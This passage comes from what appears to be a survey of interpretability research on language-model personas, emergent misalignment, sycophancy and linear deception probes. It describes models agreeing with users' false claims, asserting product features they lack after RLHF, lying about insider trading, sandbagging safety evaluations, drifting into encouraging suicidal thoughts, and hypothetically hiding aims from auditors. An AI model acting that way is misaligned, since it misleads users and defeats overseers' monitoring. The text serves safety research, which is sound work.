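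Vetter and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the documents they had found. In 21 of 23 cases the targeted feature became more active, but the models did not become coherently misaligned. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, from a model fine-tuned on documents that had been cleaned up and paired with matching prompts, and that model gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. Fine-tuning worked better on new question-answer pairs that GPT-4o mini wrote using the documents as inspiration. Gemma 3 27B, fine-tuned on 1,000 of those pairs, reached 10.4% misalignment with fewer than 10% incoherent answers, compared with 4.0% misalignment for pairs inspired by random documents.

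One proposed explanation is that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role, and that question-and-answer text does this efficiently. The experiment can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of machine-written phrasing. But it is evidence against the simple theory that any exposure to villainous text turns a model into a villain.

### The Assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped personas more broadly. They prompted Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, from editor to leviathan, and had them answer 240 questions. They discarded answers in which the model didn't really play the role, then averaged the activations for each role. Finally, they used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these averages varied most.

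In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters to roles such as evaluator and consultant. The ordinary Assistant sat almost at the consultant end, but near the middle of the other directions. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant axis by subtraction:

Assistant axis = (average activation as the default Assistant) − (average over the role-playing vectors)

Steering a model slightly away from the Assistant end made it more likely to take on another identity completely. When asked to act as a lawyer, a model normally describes itself as an AI that can help with legal questions, but the steered model more often claimed to be a lawyer. Strong steering often produced a mystical, theatrical style.

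Lu and colleagues found nearly identical main directions in the base version of Gemma 2 27B. They used text that the post-trained model had written, so the experiment shows that the base model distinguishes these characters when it reads them, but not whether it would play them the same way when writing. Steering pretrained models along the axis gave some evidence on this, since it promoted helpful human types such as consultants and coaches. Post-training seems to have moved the model to a different region of a character space that it already had.

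Models can also leave that region during a conversation. Lu and colleagues call this persona drift and found that it often occurred when users asked a model to reflect on its own workings or were in emotional distress. In a simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B moved along the axis away from the Assistant and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Ordinary coding and how-to questions kept the models in the Assistant region. As a remedy, they tested activation capping, which measures where each activation lies along the axis and pushes it back whenever it leaves the normal range. Capping reduced harmful and bizarre answers without lowering the models' capabilities. They conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its Assistant persona.

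The axis captures only part of a model's state. On ordinary chats, all the persona directions together accounted for between 19% and 34% of the variation in activations. A model also seems to retain much of the Assistant persona when it plays a character in a chat, but not when it writes a character in a story. *Many Are My Names* (2026) identified features that produce the Assistant's typical traits and found them active in about 82% of ordinary assistant samples and 57% of role-play samples. In stories, almost all of them were active in at most 2.2% of samples.

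### Transplanting and inverting a misalignment direction

Being readable in the base model does not show that a direction affects behavior, so Drake and Eberstadt also intervened. They took the misalignment direction from one Qwen2.5 model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% when they added random directions of the same size. The effect is small, but it appeared across all eight test questions. Deleting the misalignment direction from a model trained on bad medical advice cut misaligned answers from 21% to 10%, while deleting a random direction had no effect. Deleting the misalignment direction from a model trained on insecure code also had no effect.

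That last control suggests that there is no single direction for misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt compared directions from models fine-tuned on insecure code and on bad medical, financial and sports advice. After they corrected for general correlations in the activations, the cosine was 0.27 between the code and medicine directions and 0.03 to 0.12 for the other pairs. When they repeated the insecure-code training and re-estimated its direction, the cosines between the results were 0.75 to 0.84. Evidence that training had deleted one misalignment direction would therefore be little evidence about the others.

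The same experiments bear on whether post-training suppresses malice already present in the base model. If it does, pushing the model back toward its base version should release the malice. Drake and Eberstadt measured how each fine-tuning run changed the model's activations, and compared the direction of that change with the direction from the base model to the post-trained one and with the misalignment direction. Every fine-tuned version of the post-trained model moved back toward the base, with cosines between −0.75 and −0.80 along the first direction, whether it had learned secure or insecure code. Only the insecure-code models trained with LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, also moved toward misalignment. About 3.4% of their answers were misaligned, against 0.3% after full fine-tuning on the same data. So moving toward the base did not make the models malicious.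 But a cosine doesn't measure the size of a change, so the test doesn't show what a complete return to the base would do.

In the inversion experiment, Drake and Eberstadt subtracted the misalignment direction throughout training on bad medical advice, as a developer might do to keep a model safe. Misaligned answers rose from 24% to 50%, while subtracting random directions left the rate at or below its normal level. The result held in three training runs, all on a 7-billion-parameter model. This is the reverse of preventative steering, in which adding the harmful vector removed the pressure to learn the trait. Subtracting the vector seems to increase that pressure, so that training builds a stronger trait, which remains when the subtraction stops.

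The effect of deleting the direction during training depends on the data. In LoRA training on insecure code, it lowered the share of coherent prose answers that were misaligned from 5.1% to 2.0%. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the small add-on can't easily learn insecure coding alone, so it uses the existing persona as a shortcut, and that without the shortcut it learns the narrow skill. Bad medical advice is closer to general misbehavior, so learning to give it can directly make the model misbehave more broadly, even under full fine-tuning. They present this as a hypothesis about one family of models, and some of the runs behind it were not repeated.

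They also report unresolved, conflicting results about the base model. In one experiment, steering it along the misalignment direction mostly made its text incoherent, so they infer that it contains the persona but can't reliably express it. In a later, recalibrated test, steering did make the base model give misaligned answers, while two instruction-tuned models resisted. The first result suggests that post-training makes the persona usable, and the second that post-training protects against it.

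### The persona selection hypothesis

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, because predicting the text of a novel or a forum argument requires some grasp of what the people in it want. On this view, post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. Users would then be interacting with something like a character in a story, and its traits would account for most of the system's behavior.

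The hypothesis predicts that training on an example makes the Assistant more like the kind of character who would give that answer to that prompt. This fits Betley and colleagues' finding that training on insecure code led to broad misbehavior, but hardly did so when they presented the code as material for a security course. When Drake and Eberstadt described the insecure code as a requested security exercise, misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to zero, and the model's shift along the misalignment direction almost disappeared. This was one training run, but the model's behavior and activations both support the prediction.

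Other results fit less well with the idea that fine-tuning brings out a character learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning on insecure code made Qwen2.5-32B broadly misaligned with LoRA but not with full fine-tuning, although the character who writes such code is the same in both cases. *Story Imprinting* fine-tuned models on invented stories and found that the assistants also picked up arbitrary quirks, such as mentioning bees or crows after an unrelated trigger. Such quirks are hard to attribute to any character from pretraining.

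Marks and colleagues also expect audits of model internals to remain practical. If the Assistant's traits come from human writing, a dangerous trait should resemble a familiar human one, such as ambition or resentment, and the model should represent it much as it represents that trait in people. Auditors could then use examples of deceitful humans to find the direction for deceit. As evidence, Marks and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually work on its post-trained version, and that in one study fewer than 1% of features were new. They warn that this evidence may be skewed, because inherited features may be easier to interpret than those that develop during post-training.

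They do not claim that the Assistant explains all of the model's behavior. In one experiment, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message that proposed a coin flip. Heads would mean a harmless probability problem, and tails would mean planning to poison a city's water. Asked only to continue the user's text, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the experiment, its base model usually split about evenly. A model that only simulated the user would not be expected to favor heads, so post-training affected more than what the model writes as the Assistant.

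### What suppression would mean

Lee and colleagues' study gives the clearest evidence of suppression, because they measured the same neurons before and after training and then reactivated them. The evidence from chat models is weaker. Nadaf steered an ordinary Qwen model into misbehaving, although it gave no misaligned answers without steering, and the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o stays inactive on ordinary instructions. These findings show that a representation exists and is inactive in normal use, but not that alignment training made it inactive, since a base model asked a polite question might not have activated it either. Some of this evidence counts against complete removal, but none of it shows bypassing.

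On a benign reading, an inactive villain character is only something the model knows about, and removing that knowledge would make the model worse at recognizing a scam or writing a thriller. Marks and colleagues describe an "operating system" view, in which the language model has no aims of its own and only runs the simulation in which the Assistant acts. On this view, the model behaves well because the Assistant is good, and the other characters have no influence on, for example, a coding session.

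The suppression may be weak. Altering seven neurons undid GPT-2's training, and a distressed user could unintentionally draw Llama away from the Assistant. The Assistant may still be well-meaning, but good behavior in ordinary conversations gives limited assurance about unusual ones. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) raises another concern that applies even if the Assistant never drifts. If post-training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many people in the data, it may inherit values that no developer chose.

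The most serious version is what Marks and colleagues call the "shoggoth" view, after an alien creature that wears a friendly mask. In this view, the network itself has goals and plays the Assistant only as long as that serves them. When given text outside a chat, post-trained models mostly continue it as a base model would, with no sign of a separate agenda, which Marks and colleagues count as evidence against strong forms of the view. But they think the evidence overall does little to decide between the views, and they expect heavier post-training to create more opportunities for the network to develop aims that belong to no persona.

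Trait directions are poorly suited to detecting such aims. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train the model to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to have Alice lie, which might activate a direction for dishonesty. It could instead learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob is sincere when he says he doesn't know, so an auditor would find no dishonest character in the activations, even though the system as a whole is withholding information it has.

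## Sycophantic answers from models that represent the correct one

A gap between what a model represents and what it says is easiest to study when the model goes along with a user's factual mistake, such as the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, distinguishes two explanations. In blind agreement, the model has learned to please users and does not distinguish correct beliefs from mistaken ones. In "registered-but-overridden" agreement, the model's activations mark the claim as false, but other parts of the network still produce agreement. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, offer another explanation. The model may treat the user's statement as evidence but give it too much weight when revising its answer.

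The transcript looks the same in all three cases, but the model's internal state contradicts its answer only in the overridden case. A model that doesn't know a fact can also look sycophantic, so the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) use only facts that a model judges correctly.

### Where a user's opinion changes the answer

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, looked for where in the network a user's opinion takes effect. They gave seven open models, each with about 7 billion parameters, four-choice questions from MMLU. The plain prompt contained only the question. The opinion prompt added a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", which always named a wrong option chosen at random. On average, the models agreed with the wrong opinion 63.7% of the time, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%.

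These rates include questions that the models would have got wrong anyway, so they overstate sycophancy in the strict sense. Three of the seven (OPT, Pythia and Falcon) are base models with no training to please users, yet Falcon agreed about 90% of the time with users who described their level of expertise. A general tendency to continue in line with the prompt explains this better than a learned tendency to seek approval.

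To follow the answer through the network, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens, which treats each layer as if it were the last. It applies the model's own final step to the residual stream h at layer l:

p_l = softmax(W · Norm(h_l))

Norm is the model's final rescaling, W turns the vector into a score for each possible next token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The answer options' scores are rescaled so that the lowest of the four is 0 and the highest is 1.

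In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, neither the right answer nor the user's answer led in the first ten layers. Results for the plain prompt and the prompt with the user's opinion began to diverge around layers 16 to 19. The right answer pulled ahead with the plain prompt, while the user's answer was dominant by about layer 19 with the opinion prompt. In Qwen2.5 7B, the same shift came at layer 22.

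They then used activation patching to test for causation. Copying an activation from the plain run into the opinion run cut Llama's agreement with the user by 36%, and copying in the other direction raised agreement in the plain run to 47%. But they patched Llama at layer 32, its last, where the vector already contains a nearly finished answer. The experiment therefore shows that late activations determine the output, which is almost true by construction, but not whether the opinion takes over at layer 19.

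When the prompt contains an opinion, the logit lens shows no strong preference for the right answer at any layer, as the paper acknowledges. This doesn't fit the word "overridden", which also suggests that the model works out the right answer and then discards it.

### One question with and without pressure

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, ran a better-controlled version on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly without an opinion in the prompt and incorrectly with one. The model also had to choose the right answer when they swapped the letters or the texts of the options, so it could not pass by favoring a letter.

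In one of their examples, the right option is (D) helium, and (B) is hydrogen. Each prompt ends with the beginning of the model's reply, "I believe the answer is (", so the next token is the model's choice. At each layer, they measured the logit lens probabilities of the four letters, where 0.25 means no preference. They also copied the last token's activation from the plain run into the pressured run and computed how much of the original answer came back:

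recovery(l) = (Δ_patched(l) − Δ_pressured) / (Δ_plain − Δ_pressured)

Δ is the model's score for (D) minus its score for (B). If Δ is 4 in the plain run and −2 in the pressured run, and patching one layer raises it to 1, the patch recovers 3 of the 6 points lost, a recovery of 0.5. The table shows how Llama processes the helium question, using the average pattern across all retained questions.

| Layers | Plain prompt | Prompt with "I believe the answer is (B)" |
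|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | All four letters near 0.25 | All four letters near 0.25; patching restores almost nothing |
| 12 to 16 | Still near 0.25 | Still near 0.25, but patching begins to restore (D) |
| 17 to 31 | (D) rises sharply | (B) rises sharply |
| Output | (D) helium | (B) hydrogen |

The opinion therefore enters the last token's activation around layer 12, before the logit lens shows any preference. To check that this early signal was about the opinion, Chen and colleagues made a version with no opinion and swapped the letters for helium and hydrogen, so that (B) was correct. Patching from the plain run then had almost no effect before layer 17.

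The early signal was traced to a small set of attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information from one token to another. Probes on these heads recovered the user's answer in the pressured run but did poorly at recovering the correct one. Later heads retrieve the answer, and probes on them recovered (D) in the plain run and (B) under pressure. Silencing a few of the early heads removed most of Llama's sycophancy and barely affected its accuracy on plain questions. In Mistral and Gemma, the opinion signal involved more heads. Mostly the same heads were involved when the user only described the wrong answer, for example by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element".

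So in the pressured run, neither the logit lens nor these probes show the model reaching helium as its answer and then suppressing it. Information favoring helium may remain at other tokens, such as those in the option's text, which these probes did not read.

When the user instead replied to a correct answer with a vague challenge ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"), a largely different set of heads became important, and several of them strongly encoded the correct answer. Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress it. This is closer to overriding the correct answer, but the conversation already contains the model's first reply. A head could copy (D) from that reply, so the probe does not show that the model still treats helium as true.

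### A signal that the user is wrong

A model might represent the user's claim as false even if it hasn't fully worked out the right answer. To look for such a signal, Pandey ranked attention heads by how much their output differed between prompts in which the user states a wrong answer and prompts in which the user states the right one. Pandey then made a second ranking using true and false statements with no user involved. In twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, between 40% and 87% of the top heads in one ranking were also among the top heads in the other.

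Silencing the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised its agreement with wrong users from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy in judging separate statements went from 69% to 70%. Pandey infers that the model notices the error and agrees anyway, but the data support this only in part. Because the model still judged statements as well as before, its ability to detect falsehoods must not depend on these heads alone. The heads seem to carry the judgment into the reply and hold back agreement. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy stayed at 50%, which is no better than guessing if half of the statements are true, so that control gives little evidence about whether the model's knowledge was preserved.

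Silencing the heads Pandey found increases sycophancy, but silencing the heads Chen and colleagues found reduces it. The two studies used different comparisons to find their heads, which can explain the apparent contradiction. Chen and colleagues suggest that comparing wrong opinions with right ones, as Pandey did, finds heads that respond to truth, whereas their own comparison of an opinion with no opinion finds heads that carry the opinion. The model's answer may then depend on which signal is stronger.

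Pandey also compared Llama 3.1 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, which has the same base weights but newer post-training. Sycophancy fell from 39% to 3.5%, yet most of the shared heads remained, and removing the associated direction raised sycophancy by 27 percentage points, compared with 10.5 points in the older model. As with GPT-2's dormant toxicity, training changed behavior but left the underlying structure in place. Here, though, the surviving signal opposes sycophancy, so a developer would want to keep it.

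A probe trained on the sycophancy contrast also separated true from false statements, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models but only 0.61 in a fourth. Pandey considers this too weak for a working monitor. Pandey also uses "lying" only to mean a signal that separates true from false assertions, and makes no claim about intent.

### Agreement, flattery and their directions

Anthropic represents sycophancy with a single persona vector. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) instead distinguishes sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise. Repeating a user's claim that 18 − 12 = 5 is sycophantic agreement, while repeating the correct answer, 6, after the user gives it is genuine agreement. Telling the user "You are brilliant" is sycophantic praise, whatever the answer. The researchers used arithmetic and simple facts that the model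 demonstrably knew, and computed a mean-difference direction for each behavior.

In roughly the first ten layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07, and the directions separated the two behaviors with an AUROC above 0.97. The praise direction was nearly perpendicular to both in all layers. Adding the sycophantic-agreement direction changed sycophantic agreement by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, while the other behaviors changed by at most about 1 point.

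The direction seems to represent something more specific than falsehood, although the two kinds of agreement differ in whether the user's claim is true. If it represented only falsehood, adding it should also have made the model reject true claims, but genuine agreement hardly changed. However, the unsteered model agreed with almost no false claims in this dataset, so the direction describes a behavior that the model rarely showed there without steering. On a harder set of common misconceptions, without the knowledge filter, the model agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its answers, and steering was less selective.

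Pandey found that the direction for agreeing with contested opinions was nearly perpendicular to the one for factual error. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, found that factual and opinion sycophancy were represented more similarly in Gemma 3 12B than in Llama 3.1 8B. Suppressing one kind of sycophancy in a model therefore may not remove the others.

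### What feedback training changes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards answers that evaluators rate highly, so it can reinforce pleasing answers whether or not they are true. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether RLHF changes what a model represents as true or only what it asserts. The title borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard to truth.

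The test used a simulated shop in which the assistant could see product details and the customer could see only prices. In some cases the assistant's information showed that a product lacked the feature the customer wanted, and in others it didn't show whether the product had it. Before RLHF, Llama 3 8B said the product had the feature in 11.8% of cases where it was absent and 20.9% of cases where its status was unknown. After RLHF, it did so in 67.9% and 84.5% of those cases. The share of answers with the top satisfaction rating also rose sharply, to more than 80%.

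To compare claims with beliefs, they asked the model a multiple-choice question about the same fact and took the probability of its answer as its internal belief p. Its explicit claim y is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". Their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

where r is the correlation between the two. A value near 0 means that claims depend closely on beliefs, and a value near 1 means that they are unrelated. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had not become confused about the facts so much as less committed to reporting them.

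The measurement weakens this conclusion because the "internal belief" is the model's output in another format, not a reading of its activations. A gap between the two outputs shows that the model responds differently to an exam question than to a customer, but it does not reveal a hidden state.

The index can also rise even when a model's claims still follow its beliefs. Suppose a model assigns four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it calls the first two true and the others false, the index is about 0.01. If it also calls the third true, the index rises to about 0.35, even though the statements it calls true are still the ones it finds most probable. RLHF made the model much more likely to assert things, so some of the increase may come from a lower threshold for doing so rather than from indifference to truth.

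### Decodable knowledge and belief

These studies use "knows" in several senses. In one sense, Llama knows that the answer is helium if it says so when nobody objects. This ability doesn't show that the right answer is present in its activations when a user says hydrogen. In another sense, the knowledge is decodable if a probe can recover helium from the activations even when the user says hydrogen. But a probe can also recover the answer of a character in a story, or a letter copied from earlier in the conversation, so recovering helium doesn't by itself show that Llama represents it as the correct answer.

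To believe that the answer is helium, the model would also have to represent helium as the true answer, rely on that state when it answers related questions, and revise it in response to evidence. Some people deny that language models have beliefs in any meaningful sense. Even if belief means only this pattern of use, showing that a model has one requires evidence from interventions as well as from probes.

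A model that answers correctly may still be unsure, so it can be right to change its answer when a user disagrees. Suppose it gives the correct answer, helium, a probability of 50%, hydrogen 30%, and the other two options 10% each. It passes a test of knowledge because helium ranks first. A user then says the answer is hydrogen. If such users are right 60% of the time and spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options, Bayes' rule multiplies hydrogen's 0.30 by 0.60 and helium's 0.50 by about 0.13. The results are 0.18 and 0.07, so hydrogen is now the more probable answer. If the model had started with 97% on helium and 1% on each alternative, the same opinion would leave helium at about 94%, and switching would be a mistake.

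Chen and colleagues screen questions only for whether the model ranks the right answer first, and then select the wrong option that shifts the model most. The model may therefore have been nearly undecided on some of their questions.

### Separating deference from overriding

Researchers can separate the explanations by keeping the false claim the same and changing its context. Shapira and colleagues tested four commercial models from 2026, two from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5) and two from OpenAI (the Luna and Terra versions of GPT-5.6). They used questions the models had answered correctly and attributed the same wrong answer to different sources. The models changed their answers far more often when the wrong answer was attributed to an expert, textbook or lookup tool than when it was attributed to the user, and sources with a higher stated accuracy had more influence.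 When the user and a more credible source gave different wrong answers, models that switched usually followed the source. If pleasing the user were the only cause, they would have followed the user. The user still had somewhat more influence than an unnamed third party, and this difference is better evidence of sycophancy than the total rate of agreement.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) includes prompts in which the user claims to be wrong almost every time. A model that weighs evidence should barely change its answer for such a user, while a model that agrees blindly should defer as often as it does without the admission.

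Wang and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models can take a source's expertise into account, but seem to do so less when the source is the user. When the opinion was attributed to someone else, all four instruction-tuned models followed an expert more often than a beginner. Llama, for example, agreed with the expert 35% of the time and with the beginner 24%. When users described their own expertise, agreement with beginners and experts differed by less than 4 percentage points in six of the seven models and by about 7 points in Pythia, which on its own seems to favor blind agreement.

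In another control, Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. Separate tasks confirmed that the models understood the difference, yet the user's false claim had about the same effect in both conditions. This is evidence against strategic flattery, in which a model gives the user a different answer from the one it would give in private. It does not rule out a habit of agreeing with users that the model learned from training rewards, because such a habit can operate whoever sees the answer.

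In the open models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, setting 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy to zero made the models less sycophantic, but also less willing to accept correct answers from reliable sources. General abilities were largely unaffected. When the search for weights was repeated using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the selected weights were the same, compared with 70% to 85% when the sycophancy search was rerun on new samples. The two behaviors therefore share part of their mechanism, and the rest may be specific to each.

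To show directly that a model overrides its representation of the correct answer, a study would also need a probe, fitted on neutral statements, that keeps classifying the user's claim as false throughout the pressured run. Strengthening that signal would then have to restore the right answer without making the model ignore good evidence. Pandey's experiments come closest, but they mostly remove the signal and do not test how the model responds to reliable corrections.

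Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time, which makes Opus 5 look much less sycophantic. But when a credible source made the suggestion, the rates were 27% and 98%, and the suggestion was correct on half of the questions in that comparison. A model can score low on sycophancy because it rarely changes its answer for anyone, and training only to lower that score could make a model worse at accepting corrections.

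## Deception probes and their transfer from staged to natural deception

A deceptive model creates a mistaken belief, whereas a sycophantic one goes along with a mistake the user has already made. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. If a model did this well, its transcripts would look honest, so a detector that reads activations would be very useful. To fit one, researchers need examples of the model deceiving, but chat models seldom deceive in ordinary conversation, so researchers stage the deception by telling the model to lie or by giving it a part in a story. It is uncertain whether a probe fitted to staged lies also detects lies that nobody asked for.

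### The Apollo probes

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and three colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, published the best-known study of deception probes, *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). They used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and built two main training sets.

The instruction set pairs each factual statement with two prompts, one telling the model to act as an honest person and the other as a dishonest person. The statement is inserted as the model's reply, so the words are identical and only the instruction differs. The probe reads every token of the reply except the last five. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, illustrate the reason with the statement "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". The probe reads the opening words but not "largest", so it can't simply detect whether the statement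 is true.

The role-play set consists of short scenes in which a character, such as a seller who knows a car's brakes are worn, has a concrete reason to tell the truth or to mislead someone. The label records whether the model's reply was honest.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted a logistic regression, the linear probe described in the first section, on each set. It also tried mean-difference directions and features from a sparse autoencoder. It found that logistic regression was best at separating deceptive replies from text unrelated to deception, but that the methods performed about equally well at separating deceptive replies from honest ones.

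The tests used richer situations. In one, the model plays a trading bot that receives an insider tip, which company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information, and the model can admit it or lie. In the other main test, the model sandbags, deliberately doing worse than it could on a safety evaluation. Across the test sets, the AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. A probe fitted to simple facts or short scenes thus provided predictive evidence, which is the grade of evidence the default-alignment claim requires.

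Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still concluded that their probes were not good enough to serve as a robust defense. Natarajan and colleagues note that the instruction probe sometimes fired on completely honest replies and made errors when it combined token scores. A probe that scores single tokens needs a rule for scoring a whole reply of T tokens, and a common one is the average:

S = (1/T) Σ (w·h_t + b)

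Suppose a reply has 200 tokens, and a probe scores the five that contain a lie at 10 each and the other 195 at −1 each. The average is about −0.7, so averaging can miss a short lie in a long, mostly honest reply. Taking the maximum would catch it, but a single odd token could then cause an honest reply to be flagged as deceptive.

### Lies with and without an instruction

Someone monitoring a deployed model would mainly look for lies that nobody requested. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared these with instructed lies in Llama 3.1 70B. Every prompt described a scenario and a true fact, and a user then asked about the fact. In the instructed set, the prompt told the model to be honest, to fabricate or to omit information. In the spontaneous set, the scenario only gave the model an incentive to mislead, and another language model judged whether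 it did.

| Probe fitted on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | Instructed lies | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous lies | Instructed lies | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous lies | Spontaneous lies | 0.981 |
| Instructed lies | Spontaneous lies | 0.918 |

The probe transfers least well from instructed to spontaneous lies, which is the transfer developers have to rely on. The 0.918 figure is also the best result from several choices of which tokens to read. When Luikham used the probe to classify the type of deception as well, it correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, but 99.5% of honest replies.

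The directions for instructed and spontaneous lies partly overlap. Their cosine similarity was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with 0.011 by chance. Steering gave causal evidence for this overlap. On the spontaneous prompts, adding the instructed direction raised the judge's fabrication score from 6 to 85 out of 100. Subtracting it turned 97% of spontaneous fabrications into honest replies, but subtracting random directions did the same for 35%, and there were few fabrications to test.

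Luikham suggests two reasons why fitting a probe on spontaneous lies works better. These lies may leave fainter traces, so a probe that finds them can easily find the more obvious instructed ones. The judge's labels are also noisier than labels taken from the instruction, and the noise may stop the probe from relying on peculiarities of one setting. In a check of 120 replies, a human agreed with the judge on 85% of fabrication ratings and 82% of omission ratings.

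The gap in detection between staged and natural deception can be much larger. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector separated prompted lies from truthful replies almost perfectly but flagged only 9% of an 8-billion-parameter model's spontaneous lies and 2% of a 70-billion-parameter model's. The lies it missed were subtle, though.

### What an instruction probe detects

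The labels in the instruction set record which instruction the model received, not whether it lied. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for the difference. If the two instructions are equally common, the label agrees with actual lying in a share

a = ½ [(1 − d_h) + d_d]

of cases, where d_h is the rate at which the model lies when told to be honest, and d_d is the rate when told to deceive. Kumar found that 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" replies in his instruction set were actually correct answers. If the model lied in 65% of those cases and never under the honest instruction, a would be 0.825, and more than one label in six would be wrong about lying.

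Kumar then tested whether these errors affected the probe. In Gemma 3, its AUROC was between 0.998 and 1.000 both when the model lied as instructed and when it answered correctly anyway. The probe must therefore have been detecting a state that the deceptive instruction produces before any lie.

Natarajan and colleagues call this state deceptive intent. They fitted 2,000 probes and found that the wording of the instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of training facts explained only 2.5%. But a control in *The Truth Was Never Gone* supports a simpler explanation. The probes still distinguished the two instructions when applied to inserted replies that made no claim on the point at issue, so there was nothing to lie about. A probe could do this by detecting that the prompt mentions dishonesty, which prompts do not do in natural deception.

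von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, retested both Apollo probes on Llama 3.3 70B. They had the model answer factual questions as the ordinary Assistant and as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the basic comparison, every true answer comes with the Assistant's prompt and every false one with a character's prompt, so a probe could score well by recognizing the prompt. They therefore placed both answers after the character's prompt. A further test set a true answer against an instruction. For instance, the model had to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the researchers inserted either "(13)", which is right but wrongly formatted, or "[11]", which is wrong but correctly formatted.

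| Test (AUROC) | Instruction probe | Role-play probe |
|---|---|---|
| True answers after the Assistant's prompt, false ones after a character's | 0.862 | 0.941 |
| Both answers after the character's prompt | 0.438 | 0.819 |
| True answers that break a formatting instruction | 0.170 | 0.393 |

The instruction probe scored 0.170, meaning it usually rated the true answer as more deceptive. Both probes seem to respond partly to disobedience. Lying and disobeying may occur together in their training data, because post-training teaches models to be honest.

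These tests treat a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the default Assistant would say. By that definition, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it says the Earth is flat, though others might call that acting. The formatting test doesn't depend on this definition.

Better training data improves these probes. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on simple facts and on yes-or-no questions for which the prompt ordered the wrong answer. Obeying the prompt on those questions means answering falsely, so the probe has to track truth rather than obedience. It scored 0.976 when both answers came after the character's prompt, and at least 0.900 throughout the persona data in each of three models. They had designed its training to remove the flaws they were testing for, so its perfect scores on the tests for those flaws are weak evidence that it is reliable. They expect that unidentified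 flaws remain. One older probe did almost perfectly on those tests in Gemma 4 31B but scored 0.171 on the character questions.

Kumar found a similar problem with style. A nearly perfect probe fell to an average AUROC of 0.485 when Gemma 3 27B was asked to answer in eight different styles, including those of a pirate, a poet and a robot. A probe trained with four of the styles added to its data scored 0.983 on the other four. Part of this recovery came from a change of layer. The probe trained without the extra styles already scored 0.921 at the layer used in the second experiment, so the varied training added only about 0.06.

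### Why a probe can miss a signal that is present

A probe may fail on a new kind of deception because the activations contain no usable signal or because the probe reads them along the wrong direction. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) distinguished these possibilities in Llama 3.1 8B. A probe fitted on Apollo's role-play scenes had an AUROC of 0.874 on Confirm and 0.706 on Report, two versions of the insider-trading scenario, and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes fitted on examples from each target set and scored on held-out examples from the same set reached 0.936 and 0.950 on the insider-trading sets and 0.869 on sandbagging.

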